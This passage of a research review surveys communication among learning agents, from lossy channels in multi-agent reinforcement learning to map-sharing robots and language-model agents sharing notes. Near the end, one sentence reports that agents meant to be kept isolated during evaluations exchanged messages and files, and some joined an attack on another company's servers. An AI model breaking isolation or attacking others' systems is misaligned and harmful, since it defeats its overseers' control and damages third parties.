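Agents that learn over a perfect channel can come to depend on it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) trained agents centrally and then tested them on channels that lost more and more messages. The table shows the average total reward in a pursuit game, where message loss depended on the distance between agents.

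| Agents | No loss | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a perfect channel | 75.9 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
| Trained with 20% of messages dropped | 70.3 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| Also rewarded for ignoring lost messages | 134.7 | 136.9 | 135.3 | 138.0 |
| No communication | 5.2 | 23.5 | 44.8 | 71.2 |

The study's model represents a lost message as zeros. A network trained without lost messages presumably treats the zeros as content, much as Cunningham and Cao's agents treated an untried action's zero as an estimate. Dropping messages at random during training removed the problem almost entirely.

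The agents in the third row received a bonus when their actions depended on messages that arrived intact and a penalty when they depended on lost ones. The penalty alone raised the reward from about 70 to 120, and the bonus alone raised it to about 81. This suggests that learning not to act on lost messages mattered more than learning to act on intact ones, but in a second task neither the penalty nor the bonus had much effect alone.

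Other parts of the table are harder to trust. The channel should not affect agents that never communicate, yet their score rises from 5.2 to 71.2 as channel loss increases, and the study does not explain why. Most of the other scores above 40 have spreads about as large as the differences between methods. The best agents did as well with heavy loss as with none, so most of their advantage probably does not come from the content of the messages they receive. The collapse in the first row is the most reliable result, because the same agents did well on a perfect channel.

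Compressing messages harms performance less than losing them. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) compressed ten-number messages with a signal-processing method, and the receivers reconstructed them approximately. Performance fell as compression increased, but the agents still learned their tasks, and in one StarCraft battle they did much better with compressed messages than with none.

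The same study shows that a learned channel can fail when agents need to communicate. Four agents had to work together to catch two prey, and the team received a penalty whenever one agent tried alone. Agents could solve the task without communication at the smallest penalty, but not at the two larger ones, where only CommNet and MARC, Pina and colleagues' own method, succeeded. TarMAC failed even though it also had a channel. Pina and colleagues warn that inadequate messages can overload the receiving networks and harm performance.

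### Testing whether a message matters

A higher reward after adding a communication channel shows that the channel helps somehow, but not what the agents use it for. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, where the messages change another agent's behaviour. Most of the measures the paper surveyed detected only positive signalling.

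Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple payoff games with an added communication channel, and found agents whose messages predicted their own next action but had no effect on the other agent. The researchers attribute this to the task and the design of the policy. For example, it can happen when one network produces both the message and the action, because both then reflect the same internal features even if the other agent ignores the message.

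*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* proposes the *causal influence of communication*, which measures how much a message changes the receiver's behaviour. The tester keeps the situation fixed, substitutes each possible message, and records how the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. Suppose A sends both signals equally often, and B goes to X 90% of the time after signal 0 and 10% after signal 1. The signal then removes 0.53 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about whether B goes to X, so the influence is 0.53 bits. If B goes to X half the time after either signal, the influence is zero.

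A test of whether B uses A's messages has to hold the situation fixed, because averaging over different situations can hide the effect. If A truthfully announces its move and the payoffs change every round, B's best reply to the same announcement is sometimes left and sometimes right. Averaged over many rounds, B's moves look unrelated to A's messages, although B uses every one. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 survey, accepts causal influence as the decisive test of whether agents are communicating.

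Messages can change an agent's behaviour without improving its results much. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, a 2025 study on a 6 by 6 grid, the second agent went right 38% of the time after message 0 and 29% after message 1, so the messages appear to have affected its behaviour. Replacing every message with 0 lowered the success rate only from 89.4% to 88.6%. When the agents had partial views, where messages should matter more, the rate fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. The paper presents the drop as confirmation that the agents use their messages, but its small size also shows that the messages helped very little. Message 0 was also a poor substitute because it was one of the two ordinary messages, so the receiver got nothing unusual.

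More recent studies remove or change parts of agents' messages to test which parts matter. *Decentralized Master-Mind*, a 2026 study of agents that plan paths around each other, let trained agents broadcast a learned summary and their current intention, which they revise over several rounds. When neighbours received only the first version of the intention, performance fell to about the level of sending no intention. As the study notes, such tests show what trained agents rely on, but agents trained from the start without a component might learn to manage without it.

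Testers can also use a message's measured value to save bandwidth. *MUTE*, another 2026 method, estimates how much each message adds to the others and trains agents to stop sending those that add little. An estimator given only the messages led to about the same win rate as one also given the state, and usually to less traffic.

### Agents whose concepts differ

Agents may also start with different vocabularies. *Knowledge Improvement and Diversity under Interaction-Driven Adaptation of Learned Ontologies* (Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat, 2021) studies agents that each learn their own categories. The objects in the agents' world have properties such as "can move" or "has sharp nails", and each object has one correct decision, such as hunt, leave or collect. Each agent learns a decision tree from a few labelled examples and converts it into an ontology in which every branch is a class of objects.

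Suppose agent A has learned to hunt things that can move and have no sharp nails, and agent B has learned to hunt anything with eyes. Both leave rocks alone, but B would hunt a lion and A would not. The agent whose recent decisions earned less adapts to the other. If that is B, it asks A for the definition of the class that contains the lion, "can move and has sharp nails", and splits its own class in two. B now leaves alone things with eyes that fit A's definition and still hunts all other things with eyes.

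Bourahla and colleagues ran 5,400 simulations of 40,000 interactions each. The agents agreed on about half of the objects at the start and on nearly all by the end. Average accuracy over all objects rose from 0.56 to 0.79, but the gain depended heavily on group size.

| Agents | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Runs that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 141 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 44 |
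| 10 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0 |

Accuracy fell in 3.5% of all runs, but in about 13% of those with two agents. An agent can be right about an object and still have the lower payoff, because the payoff comes from its decisions on a sample of objects that may not include that one. It then replaces a correct decision with a wrong one. In a pair, nobody else remembers the right answer, but in a large group some other agent probably does and can spread it later, so diversity within the group limits the damage. The sender's competence matters, but a general score is only a rough guide to competence on one question.

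In 90.78% of the runs, the agents still had different ontologies at the end. Two agents can make the same decision for different reasons, for example when one checks for sharp nails and the other for eyes. Agents can therefore agree on what to do without sharing the same concepts, which weakens the case for imposing one complete ontology on every agent.

The agents did share a vocabulary, however. They all perceived the same properties and knew the same names for the decisions. Without these, B could not have understood A's definition. The agents also learned from labelled examples, not from trial and error, and used rewards only to decide which agent gave way.

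### Mapping one robot's terms onto another's

Agents with different bodies can keep their own terms if a common ontology connects them. *Transfer Learning Method Using Ontology for Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kono, Murata and colleagues, 2014) tested this with simulated hunters that chase one prey on a 7 by 7 grid. Some hunters move one cell up, down, left or right, some move diagonally, and some can jump two cells. Designers link each concrete action to an abstract one, so that "one cell right" and "two cells right" both belong to a class for moving right. A second ontology does the same for states. With ten kinds of robot, this takes ten mappings, compared with the 45 that direct translation between every pair would take.

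A hunter that receives another's Q-table looks up its own state and action in the ontology, finds the sender's equivalents, and chooses its moves using the average of its own Q-value and the sender's. It updates only its own Q-table. The table below shows the number of steps hunters with transfer needed to catch the prey, as a percentage of the number needed without transfer.

| What differs between sender and receiver | First 100 episodes | Last 100 of 10,000 |
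|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 64% |
| Actions | 42% | 106% |
| States (a third hunter joins) | 6% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 51% |

Transfer greatly improved early performance in every group. When the actions differed, the early gain was smaller and the final result was slightly worse than without transfer, perhaps because a one-cell step and a two-cell jump are only roughly equivalent. The large final gains in the harder tasks probably exaggerate the benefit. Even hunters that received a table from their own kind in the same task ended with much better results than hunters without transfer, which suggests that the latter had not finished learning.

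The quality of the result depends on how well the designer draws the mappings. Kono and colleagues acknowledge that less experienced designers may choose badly, and they want robots to revise the ontology themselves. Wang and colleagues used another solution for hopping robots whose action labels differed. The robots kept private output layers, so each learned its own translation.

### Choosing between a fixed vocabulary and a learned one

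A fixed vocabulary works from the first message for any agent that knows it, but the meanings in a learned code are arbitrary. Six goals and six symbols allow 720 equally good codes, so if two teams each settle on one at random, a speaker from one team and a listener from the other will agree on average about only one goal. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) addresses this problem by randomising the channel during training. It also describes positive listening as a weak requirement and defines a stricter version that accounts for how sensitive a listener is to different messages.

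Agents can learn an existing code if it does not change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) reports that newly initialised agents learned from the messages of a trained sender whose network was kept fixed. Over 30 training runs, they learned faster when the sender had been trained to keep its messages consistent over time. The new agents still needed experience to learn the code, which agents with a shared ontology do not.

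People can also read messages in a fixed vocabulary, so they can tell when an agent has reported a false obstacle. With a learned code, researchers need interventions like those of Lowe and colleagues even to establish whether messages affect the agents that receive them.

The advantage of a learned code is that it can select which information to send. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents that learned a given language with agents that sent raw observations. Raw observations contained the most information but were harder to learn from because they were uncompressed. Agents that learned the language did about as well as agents whose messages came from a perfect describer. Learning the language improved performance even when agents sent no messages, presumably because the descriptions taught them which features of the world to notice. An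 existing human vocabulary can therefore also provide the compression.

On a small grid with known cells, nine bits per record are hard to improve on for reporting facts, so a learned code adds little. It can help more when observations are images or when designers did not foresee a useful message. For example, a list of cells and labels cannot express "I will wait until you are through the corridor". Designers can add that message if they think of it, but agents whose messages have no preset meanings may learn it themselves if their training gets past the deadlock.

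## Trials with robots that build a common map

Robots that explore a building together share observations much as the grid-world agents do. Each robot keeps an *occupancy map*, which divides the floor into square cells and labels each one free, occupied or unknown. The building or site is the bounded environment, although the robots don't know its layout at the start.

In simulation, researchers can run the same robots in the same building many times, with and without sharing. Laboratory trials show whether physical robots can carry out a method, usually with a few machines. Field trials expose a whole system to real tunnels and failing radio links, but they are hard to repeat with only the sharing switched off.

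### Agreeing on where things are

Merging two occupancy maps is easy if the robots use the same cell size and the same coordinate frame, with a common origin and directions. In *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows*, Rossano, Lim and How (2026) assume this in their simulations, and also that every robot knows its own position perfectly. The robots fill gaps from each other's maps, as the grid-world agents do. If one map shows a cell as free and the other as occupied, the merged map shows it as occupied, whereas Du and colleagues' agents keep the more recent record. This cautious rule suits buildings where nothing moves, but if a robot records a passing person as an obstacle, another robot's later, correct report does not clear the cell.

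Physical robots must work out how their coordinate frames relate before they can merge their maps. An error of two degrees in the estimated rotation between two robots' frames shifts a wall 50 metres away by about 1.75 metres, which is more than three half-metre grid cells. The merged map may then show the same wall twice or block a doorway.

*DARE-SLAM* (2021) describes one way to build a common map when the robots' starting positions are known and their paths partly overlap. A base station looks for laser scans that two robots took of the same place, rejects matches that conflict with the robots' recorded movements or with other matches, and then adjusts all the paths together to fit the remaining matches. A robot that has seen none of the same places as its peers provides no matches, so some overlap between paths is useful, even though exploration methods try to minimise it.

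### Dividing the unexplored area

Most methods send robots to *frontiers*, the boundaries between free and unknown cells. Rossano and colleagues' robots group nearby frontiers into regions and hold an auction when they meet. A robot bids more for a region the more area it expects to reveal there, the farther the region is from those other robots have claimed, and the shorter the trip. The highest bidder takes the region it bid on, and the rest bid again.

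Suppose robots A and B can each go east or west, and a bid combines three equally weighted terms, each between 0 and 1. The expected gain is 1 in the east and 0.8 in the west. The west is at distance 1 from both robots, while the east is at distance 0.25 from A and 0.3 from B. A bids 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the east, B bids 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and A wins. For B, the third term, distance from A's region, is now 0 for the east and 1 for the west. B's bids are therefore 0.7 for the east and 0.8 − 1 + 1 = 0.8 for the west, so B goes west even though the east is nearer and has a higher expected gain.

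Each robot also stores its peers' intended destinations with the time it learned them, and passes these on to robots it meets later.

### Sending a map as an action

Robots can also learn when to communicate. In *Investigating the Impact of Communication-Induced Action Space on Exploration of Unknown Environments*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2024) trained four simulated robots on grids of 50 by 50 cells. At each step, a robot can move in one of eight directions, stay still, or communicate. Robots that communicate merge their maps if they are within range of each other, directly or through a chain of other robots. A robot therefore can't explore during a step in which it communicates.

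The researchers compared four reward designs:

- Exploration only: a robot earns up to 1 point per move for newly discovered cells, with penalties for collisions, standing still and similar behaviour.
- Communication: it also earns a reward for cells it gains from others' maps, divided by the number of cells still unknown.
- Recent progress: the communication reward also depends on progress in the previous step.
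- Discoveries since contact: the communication reward grows with what the robot has discovered since it last communicated with its partners. It is divided by 9, the most cells one move can reveal, and two of the penalties disappear.

The last change greatly increases the reward for communication. If a robot gains 90 cells from a message while 1,000 are unknown, its reward is 0.09 under the second design and at least 8 under the fourth.

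The table shows the results in 100 simulated arenas. Overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the average similarity between the areas that two robots explored themselves. A team finishes when it has explored 90% of the free cells.

| Reward design | Steps to 90% | Overlap | Data shared | Arenas finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 557 | 0.28 | 476 | 60% |
| Communication | 487 | 0.25 | 490 | 64% |
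| Recent progress | 511 | 0.25 | 0 | 79% |
| Discoveries since contact | 454 | 0.25 | 574 | 86% |

The robots in the third row shared nothing but had the same low overlap as those in the second and fourth, so the lower overlap doesn't prove that rewarding communication works, although Calzolari and colleagues take it as proof. The third-row robots also finished more arenas than those in the first two rows, so the reward must have changed how they explored in some way that didn't depend on sharing. The fourth design did best on every measure, but it changed several things at once, which makes it hard to credit the communication.

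The study used four simulated TurtleBot3s, which are small wheeled robots, in the Gazebo simulator, which models their motion and laser scanners. Each of the four designs had one run from each of four sets of starting positions, and a run ended at 90% coverage or the first collision. Only one of the 16 runs reached 90%. Average coverage was 60% for exploration only, 41% for communication, 48% for recent progress and 58% for discoveries since contact, so the advantage of the best design disappeared in the more realistic simulator. The robots trained with a shared critic, so this is evidence about centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), although the paper describes its method as decentralised.

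A companion study, *Reinforcement Learning Driven Multi-Robot Exploration via Explicit Communication and Density-Based Frontier Search* (2024), treats communicating as worth a step only if it adds more than five cells to a robot's map, because a move reveals at most five. One reward function led robots to communicate so often that they frequently stood still.

### Relaying plans

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration with Probabilistic Peer Intent and Multi-hop Plan Propagation* (Jamwal, Chebrolu and Kalyanakrishnan, 2026) studies robots that plan rather than learn by reinforcement. Each robot simulates many possible routes on its own map and chooses one that should reveal the most. In the baseline, robots within 15 metres and in line of sight send each other their planned routes, and each assumes that its peers will explore the areas along the routes they sent.

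The researchers tested two additions. *Peer intent* penalises routes that pass close to a peer's planned route. The penalty at each point falls smoothly with distance, to about 61% of its maximum at one metre and 14% at two. *Relaying* lets robots forward plans they receive from others. A relayed plan keeps its original time stamp, and robots discard plans older than five seconds, which limits the harm from outdated information.

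The table gives the average time in seconds for the team to cover 95% of the simulated environment, over ten runs.

| Method | Forest, 5 robots | Urban, 5 | Tunnel, 5 | Forest, 12 | Urban, 12 | Tunnel, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117.0 | 169.4 | 100.4 | 59.5 | 171.6 | 106.4 |
| With peer intent | 94.5 | 179.5 | 106.4 | 55.0 | 168.3 | 99.4 |
| With relaying | 93.2 | 170.7 | 103.2 | 55.4 | 166.0 | 89.6 |
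| With both | 95.1 | 177.0 | 117.4 | 62.0 | 183.8 | 108.7 |

With five robots in the forest, either addition cut the time by about a fifth. That gain may be partly due to chance, because the baseline's times varied widely (a spread of 31 seconds) and robots that did not coordinate needed only 111.4 seconds. Neither addition helped eight robots in the forest, and both slightly slowed teams of five in the urban and tunnel environments.

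In the urban and tunnel environments, teams of twelve uncoordinated robots were highly competitive with coordinated ones. Jamwal and colleagues suggest that the passages spread the robots out. Where the layout does this, messages about plans may not be worth sending. Adding robots did not always help. In the urban environment, the baseline took about as long with twelve robots as with five, while the share of the explored area mapped by at least two robots rose from 54% to 80%.

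The two additions also worked badly together. Relaying gives each robot more plans to avoid, and in a tunnel many of those plans use the same corridor. A robot that must pass through the corridor to reach a different area incurs a penalty, even though it would not duplicate another robot's work. With a shared coordinate frame, robots can detect that two routes are close, but not whether the routes serve the same purpose.

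### Fast coverage and well-informed robots

The time to 95% coverage is based on what the robots have seen as a team. An individual robot's map may cover much less, because robots in Jamwal and colleagues' experiments relayed plans but not maps. The table compares the baseline with the version that uses both additions, for five robots. The last two columns show how much of the environment the least-informed robot had on its map when the team reached 95%.

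| Environment | Time, baseline | Time, both | Least-informed robot, baseline | Least-informed robot, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 150.9 s | 167.4 s | 62% | 72% |
| Forest | 117.0 s | 95.1 s | 64% | 56% |
| Urban | 169.4 s | 177.0 s | 76% | 88% |
| Tunnel | 100.4 s | 117.4 s | 67% | 70% |

In the forest, the robots finished sooner, but the least-informed robot had less of the map. In the other three environments, they took longer and that robot had more of it. A plausible reason is that robots that spread out cover ground quickly but meet less often to exchange maps. Which measure matters depends on the task. Rescuers who collect the robots at the exit can merge their maps there, but a robot that must find its own way to a casualty needs to carry the map.

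The version with both additions also sent 231 to 342 kilobytes of plans per second, compared with 47 to 78 for the baseline.

Jamwal and colleagues then tested this version in the laboratory on three physical TurtleBot3 robots in several indoor arenas. The robots exchanged plans and mapped the arenas successfully. The test did not compare them with robots that shared less, so the evidence that sharing more helps comes only from the simulations.

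### When the radio link fails

Achey, Crockett and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration*, measured the radio signal between two physical platforms in a narrow corridor. The signal stayed strong over 40 metres of line of sight, but dropped rapidly once one platform turned a corner, and the connection eventually failed. Robots that explore different corridors will therefore often be out of contact.

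Robots can return to communicate, but this takes time. In Achey and colleagues' simulations of caves, a scout chooses where to transmit by adding up the time it would take to reach each place, send the data and return to exploring. The best place depends on the size of the message. At one megabit per second, a status report of 1 kilobyte takes about 8 milliseconds to send, while 100 megabytes of laser scans take over 13 minutes, so only the large message justifies a long trip to a stronger signal. The method cut travel by up to 58% and exploration time by up to 52% compared with simpler strategies, such as always returning to meet.

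Rossano and colleagues' robots schedule opportunities to communicate but may skip them. As the time approaches, a robot looks for a route to the agreed place that passes unexplored frontiers. If it cannot find one that would get it there in time, it keeps exploring, but after many missed opportunities it must attend. This method reduced exploration time by up to 23% in simulation. In *FlyKites* (2025), robots instead commit to meeting in pairs, and these pairs link the team in a ring, so information eventually reaches every robot. Robots that meet by chance also exchange data but leave the schedule unchanged.

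The field evidence comes mainly from underground exploration. In the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams of robots had to find objects where radio contact was limited. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (Rouček, Pecka and colleagues, 2021) reports that a mixed team of robots came third in both the tunnel and urban rounds. *Autonomous Teamed Exploration of Subterranean Environments using Legged and Aerial Robots* (2021) describes large-scale field deployments and simulations of robots that align their maps, explore beyond radio range and return after a set time. These results show that teams can keep working when communication drops out, but not how much the shared maps contributed, because a contest result also depends on the robots' sensors, legs, wheels and operators.

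Another underground system, described in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), sends only the differences between maps to reduce the risk of overloading the network. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells, a full map takes 625 bytes at two bits per cell, while nine newly seen cells and their positions take about 16 bytes. The saving matters much more for detailed three-dimensional maps.

### Fleets that pool what they learn

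Robots can share what they have learned as well as what they have seen. The closest physical example of decentralised training and execution (DTDE) is the laboratory swarm in *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (Ben Zion, Fersula and colleagues, 2021). It has up to 64 robots, each about five centimetres wide, which have to gather in a lit spot that covers 6% of their arena. Each robot starts with random policy weights and scores itself by the average light it has measured. When two robots come within about seven centimetres of each other, they exchange weights and scores, and the robot with the lower score adopts the other's policy.

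The proportion of robots in the light rose to about 40%, averaged over four runs, although spread-out robots were usually too far apart to communicate. Ben Zion and colleagues attribute this rise to collisions, which keep the robots moving and meeting new neighbours. A robot's score does not always reflect how good its policy is, so a robot that has spent time in the light by luck can spread a bad policy. Adopting whole policies avoids the problems of averaging mismatched networks, but it reduces diversity when one policy spreads to every robot.

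Larger robots have so far pooled their experience through a central learner. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 16 physical two-armed robots on eight tasks, such as restocking shelves and making tea. The robots started from a policy trained on earlier data and sent their successes, failures and human corrections to one common buffer. After four hours, or about 60 hours of robot time, the average score on the four longest tasks had risen from 0.79 to 0.91. The trial did not include robots that each learned alone, so it shows the value of further practice more clearly than the value of sharing.

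*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) directly tested the effect of fleet size, with up to 96 physical robots. The researchers trained a common policy centrally to imitate the robots' own successful attempts, without reinforcement learning. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure. When an attempt failed, the system looked for similar moments in any robot's successful attempts and trained on those more often. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no data.

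| Policy for packing a phone into its box | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before pooling | 79.2% |
| 16 robots, successes sampled at random | 64.2% |
| 16 robots, successes chosen to match failures | 86.7% |
| 96 robots, successes chosen to match failures | 98.3% |

With 16 robots, training on randomly chosen successes made the policy worse. Pooled experience helped only when the system selected what was relevant to the policy's current failures, much as Gerstgrasser and colleagues' agents gained from surprising transitions but not from random ones. With eight robots, even the full method did worse than the starting policy on this task and on assembling a stool, possibly because the smaller group did not collect enough varied successes.

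Each robot practised for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much data as 16. The trial therefore does not show whether a policy learns more from 96 robots than from 16 that practise six times as long. Faults occurred every 22 minutes on average but took up only 1.3% of total robot time, which shows that a large fleet can keep learning when individual robots fail.

All the robots in that trial were the same model, with the same joints and cameras. Sharing between different bodies is harder. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, notes that learned policies are often tied to one body, so designers must align joints and sensors before transferring them. It also warns that a network can spread unsafe knowledge through a whole fleet.

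In *Multi-Agent Probabilistic Ensembles with Trajectory Sampling for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2024) simulate cars that pool experience without a central learner. Each car exchanges samples with neighbours in radio range and uses them to learn a model of how traffic responds. Like Lidard and colleagues, they prove that a larger communication range lowers the upper bound on group regret when each learner has its own copy of the environment.

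## Experiments with language-model agents that share notes and memories

Agents built on large language models start with a common vocabulary. They know natural language and the main programming languages, so one agent can read another's message or run its code without the practice that learned protocols require. In the studies below, the agents' weights mostly stay fixed. The agents learn within a task from the text they have read so far, or across tasks from notes that they store and reread.

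These experiments therefore provide no evidence about averaging weights or training on borrowed transitions. A note helps only if the agent finds it and it fits within the amount of text the model can read at once. The models also have knowledge from their original training, so even an agent working alone does not start from scratch. Researchers usually measure resource use in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

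### A message board that agents may ignore

A common language does not tell agents whether they are working on the same problem, or make them talk. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested whether agents share information when nobody asks them to. Each run has five copies of one model in separate workspaces. Each agent has to predict eight hidden mathematical functions, which turn six numbers into one. The agent can query each function at a limited number of points, and then writes a program that predicts the outputs at new points. Its score for a function is

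1 / (1 + mean squared error),

so a perfect program scores 1, and one that always answers zero scores about 0.5. Each agent's score depends only on its own predictions.

In half of the main comparison, the instructions include an extra sentence saying that a shared message board is available. The instructions do not mention other agents or ask for cooperation. The table gives the results when all five agents had the same eight functions, without knowing it, and could make eight queries per function. Each row is an average over ten sets of functions.

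| Model | Score without a board | Messages per run | Gain with a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | 0.314 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | 0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | 0.104 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | 0.023 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | 0.019 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | 0.015 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | 0.012 |
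| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.021 |

Argon's score rose to 0.943, which corresponds to a fall in squared error from about 0.59 to 0.06. Sol and Astra gained about 0.1, and the other ten models gained little or nothing. Stronger models tended to post more, but the number of messages does not explain the gains. Argon posted about as often as Sol but gained almost three times as much.

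The timing of the messages may explain the difference. Five agents with eight queries each can collect 40 useful observations of a function only if they query different points, because the functions have no noise. In a run that Eichhorn and colleagues describe, Astra agents first shared results after seven of their eight queries per function, when they had few queries left to divide. Argon agents asked each other to hold their queries, waited for early results and then divided the remaining points. Most Fable agents found an empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, usually too late for anyone to use. This explanation rests on a few transcripts and on message labels that another language model assigned and no human checked.

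### Scarce data and shared tasks

Eichhorn and colleagues then varied the query budget (4, 8, 16 or 32 per function) and the number of functions the agents had in common (0, 4 or 8), using five of the models. Varying the number in common directly tests relevance.

The four models that communicated posted more, on average, when agents shared functions. The effect of overlap alone was statistically clear only for Astra, and for Sol it depended on the budget. At 16 queries, before reading any message from a peer, Sol's agents posted about as often with no functions in common (3.4 posts per run) as with all eight (3.6). After reading one, they posted 7.7 times with none in common and 31.8 times with all eight. In one run without shared functions, a Sol agent answered a proposal to pool data by reporting that its values did not match, and it never posted again. Agents with a shared ontology can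 easily check whether their functions match, because two different functions will almost never give the same output at the same point.

Sol and Astra also gained most when all functions were shared and the budget was 8 or 16. The scores are weaker evidence about overlap than the message counts, because the researchers compared every board run with isolated agents from the full-overlap condition. At lower overlap, most agents therefore had different functions from their comparison agents.

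According to theories of human social learning, people rely more on others when learning alone is difficult. Terra and Fable fit this pattern, posting more at small budgets, but Sol and Astra posted most at 8 and 16 queries. With 32 queries, the gains from sharing largely disappeared, and one Sol agent reasoned that this was probably enough to work alone. With four queries, Sol and Astra also gained little, although five agents could have pooled 20 observations per function, more than a lone agent had with a budget of 16. In the transcripts the researchers read, the agents mostly sent broad requests for advice and rarely noticed that they had the same functions. All agents in a group had the same budget, so a smaller budget both increased each agent's need for help and reduced what its peers could offer, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

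In a further test without a board, the researchers left a request for data from a fictitious agent in a shared folder, which the instructions did not mention. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight queries, and fewer with 32. Luna agents never replied, although 149 of 150 came across the request, and some Fable agents judged it irrelevant or untrustworthy. With an empty folder, no agent tried to communicate. Agents can also start sharing without such a prompt, and this may not serve the people running them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during evaluations exchanged messages and files, and some joined an attack on another company's servers.

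### Teams with instructions to share

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) instead told agents to share. Identical agents work on one task at the same time and write to a common log. Each agent is told to claim a different approach, publish measured results, and adopt a peer's approach only after seeing a clearly better result. Even when adopting it, the agent should keep one variation of its own. These rules check the sender's competence and preserve the group's diversity.

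The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid-world games that come without instructions. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that still fails most of the 25 games. The table shows how often at least one member of a group completed a game.

| Group size | Working independently | Communicating | Independent agents needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

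Communicating agents used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent ones, but 33 independent agents would have used almost five times as many as a team of five communicating agents. The gain came from only four games. In one of them, 64 single agents all failed, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of trials.

Communication did not help at small budgets. Independent agents were ahead until each had used about 400,000 output tokens, and when five agents split one agent's allowance of moves, they did worse than a single agent in both games tested. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, two agents that shared findings did no better than two independent attempts. Park and colleagues suggest that agents need a reliable measure of progress, such as completing a level, to recognise which of their peers' findings are worth adopting.

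In a packing problem, a natural-language message let one agent use another's idea without reading its code. Agents had three hours to write a program that fits irregular pieces into a small rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its own program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the message and made it work. A third extended the rule to count the walls of the rectangle. Their team scored 0.945. The best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883, and those 60 agents had the same total working time as the 20 teams.

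### Networks, copying and the loss of variety

Language-model agents copy one another heavily when no rules protect diversity. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) tested this in a bounded environment with shared coordinates. Sixteen copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b searched a grid of 101 by 101 cells, each of which hid a payoff between 0 and 100. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a cell after seeing its own past results and those of three neighbours. The goal was to maximise the total payoff over all rounds.

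The researchers used eight networks. Each agent had three neighbours in every network, but the average number of links between two agents ranged from 2.20 to 3.87, so information spread faster in some networks than in others. The 60 landscapes had three levels of difficulty, and the hardest had more misleading local peaks and fewer good cells. The researchers compared the agents with Bayesian optimisers, programs that build a statistical model of the landscape from the same observations, and with data from an older experiment with people.

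| Agents | Change in average payoff per extra link between agents | Groups that found a payoff of at least 99 | Choices that copied a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, standard instructions | −0.41 (not significant) | 25–54% | 77% |
| Language model, random first choice | −1.37 | 62–76% | 86% |
| Bayesian optimisers | −0.99 and −1.26 | 91–99% | 74–75% |
| People, on other landscapes | −4.65 | not comparable | 54% |

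With the standard instructions, almost every agent began at the centre of the grid (7,677 of 7,680 first choices), so sixteen agents learned the value of only one cell in the first round. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points. The choice of network made a difference of less than 3 points, and only when the agents had first spread out, because they gained from fast communication once they had different things to report.

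Earlier simulations predicted that slower networks would do better on difficult landscapes because they preserve variety, and the sparse groups in SAPIENS did better on the crafting task with merging paths. He and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the network depended on difficulty, but none of their networks was as dense as the fully connected groups in SAPIENS. Their measure also rewards early success, which favours faster networks. By the final round, the network made no significant difference.

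The agents' choices soon converged. With random first choices, the average distance between them fell to 2–3 cells by the last round, compared with 10 in the human groups. An individual's copying was less strongly correlated with its payoff among the language-model agents (0.25 for the standard agents and 0.42 for those that started at random) than among people (0.69) or the optimisers (about 0.9). This suggests that the language models often moved towards their neighbours without choosing the most successful ones.

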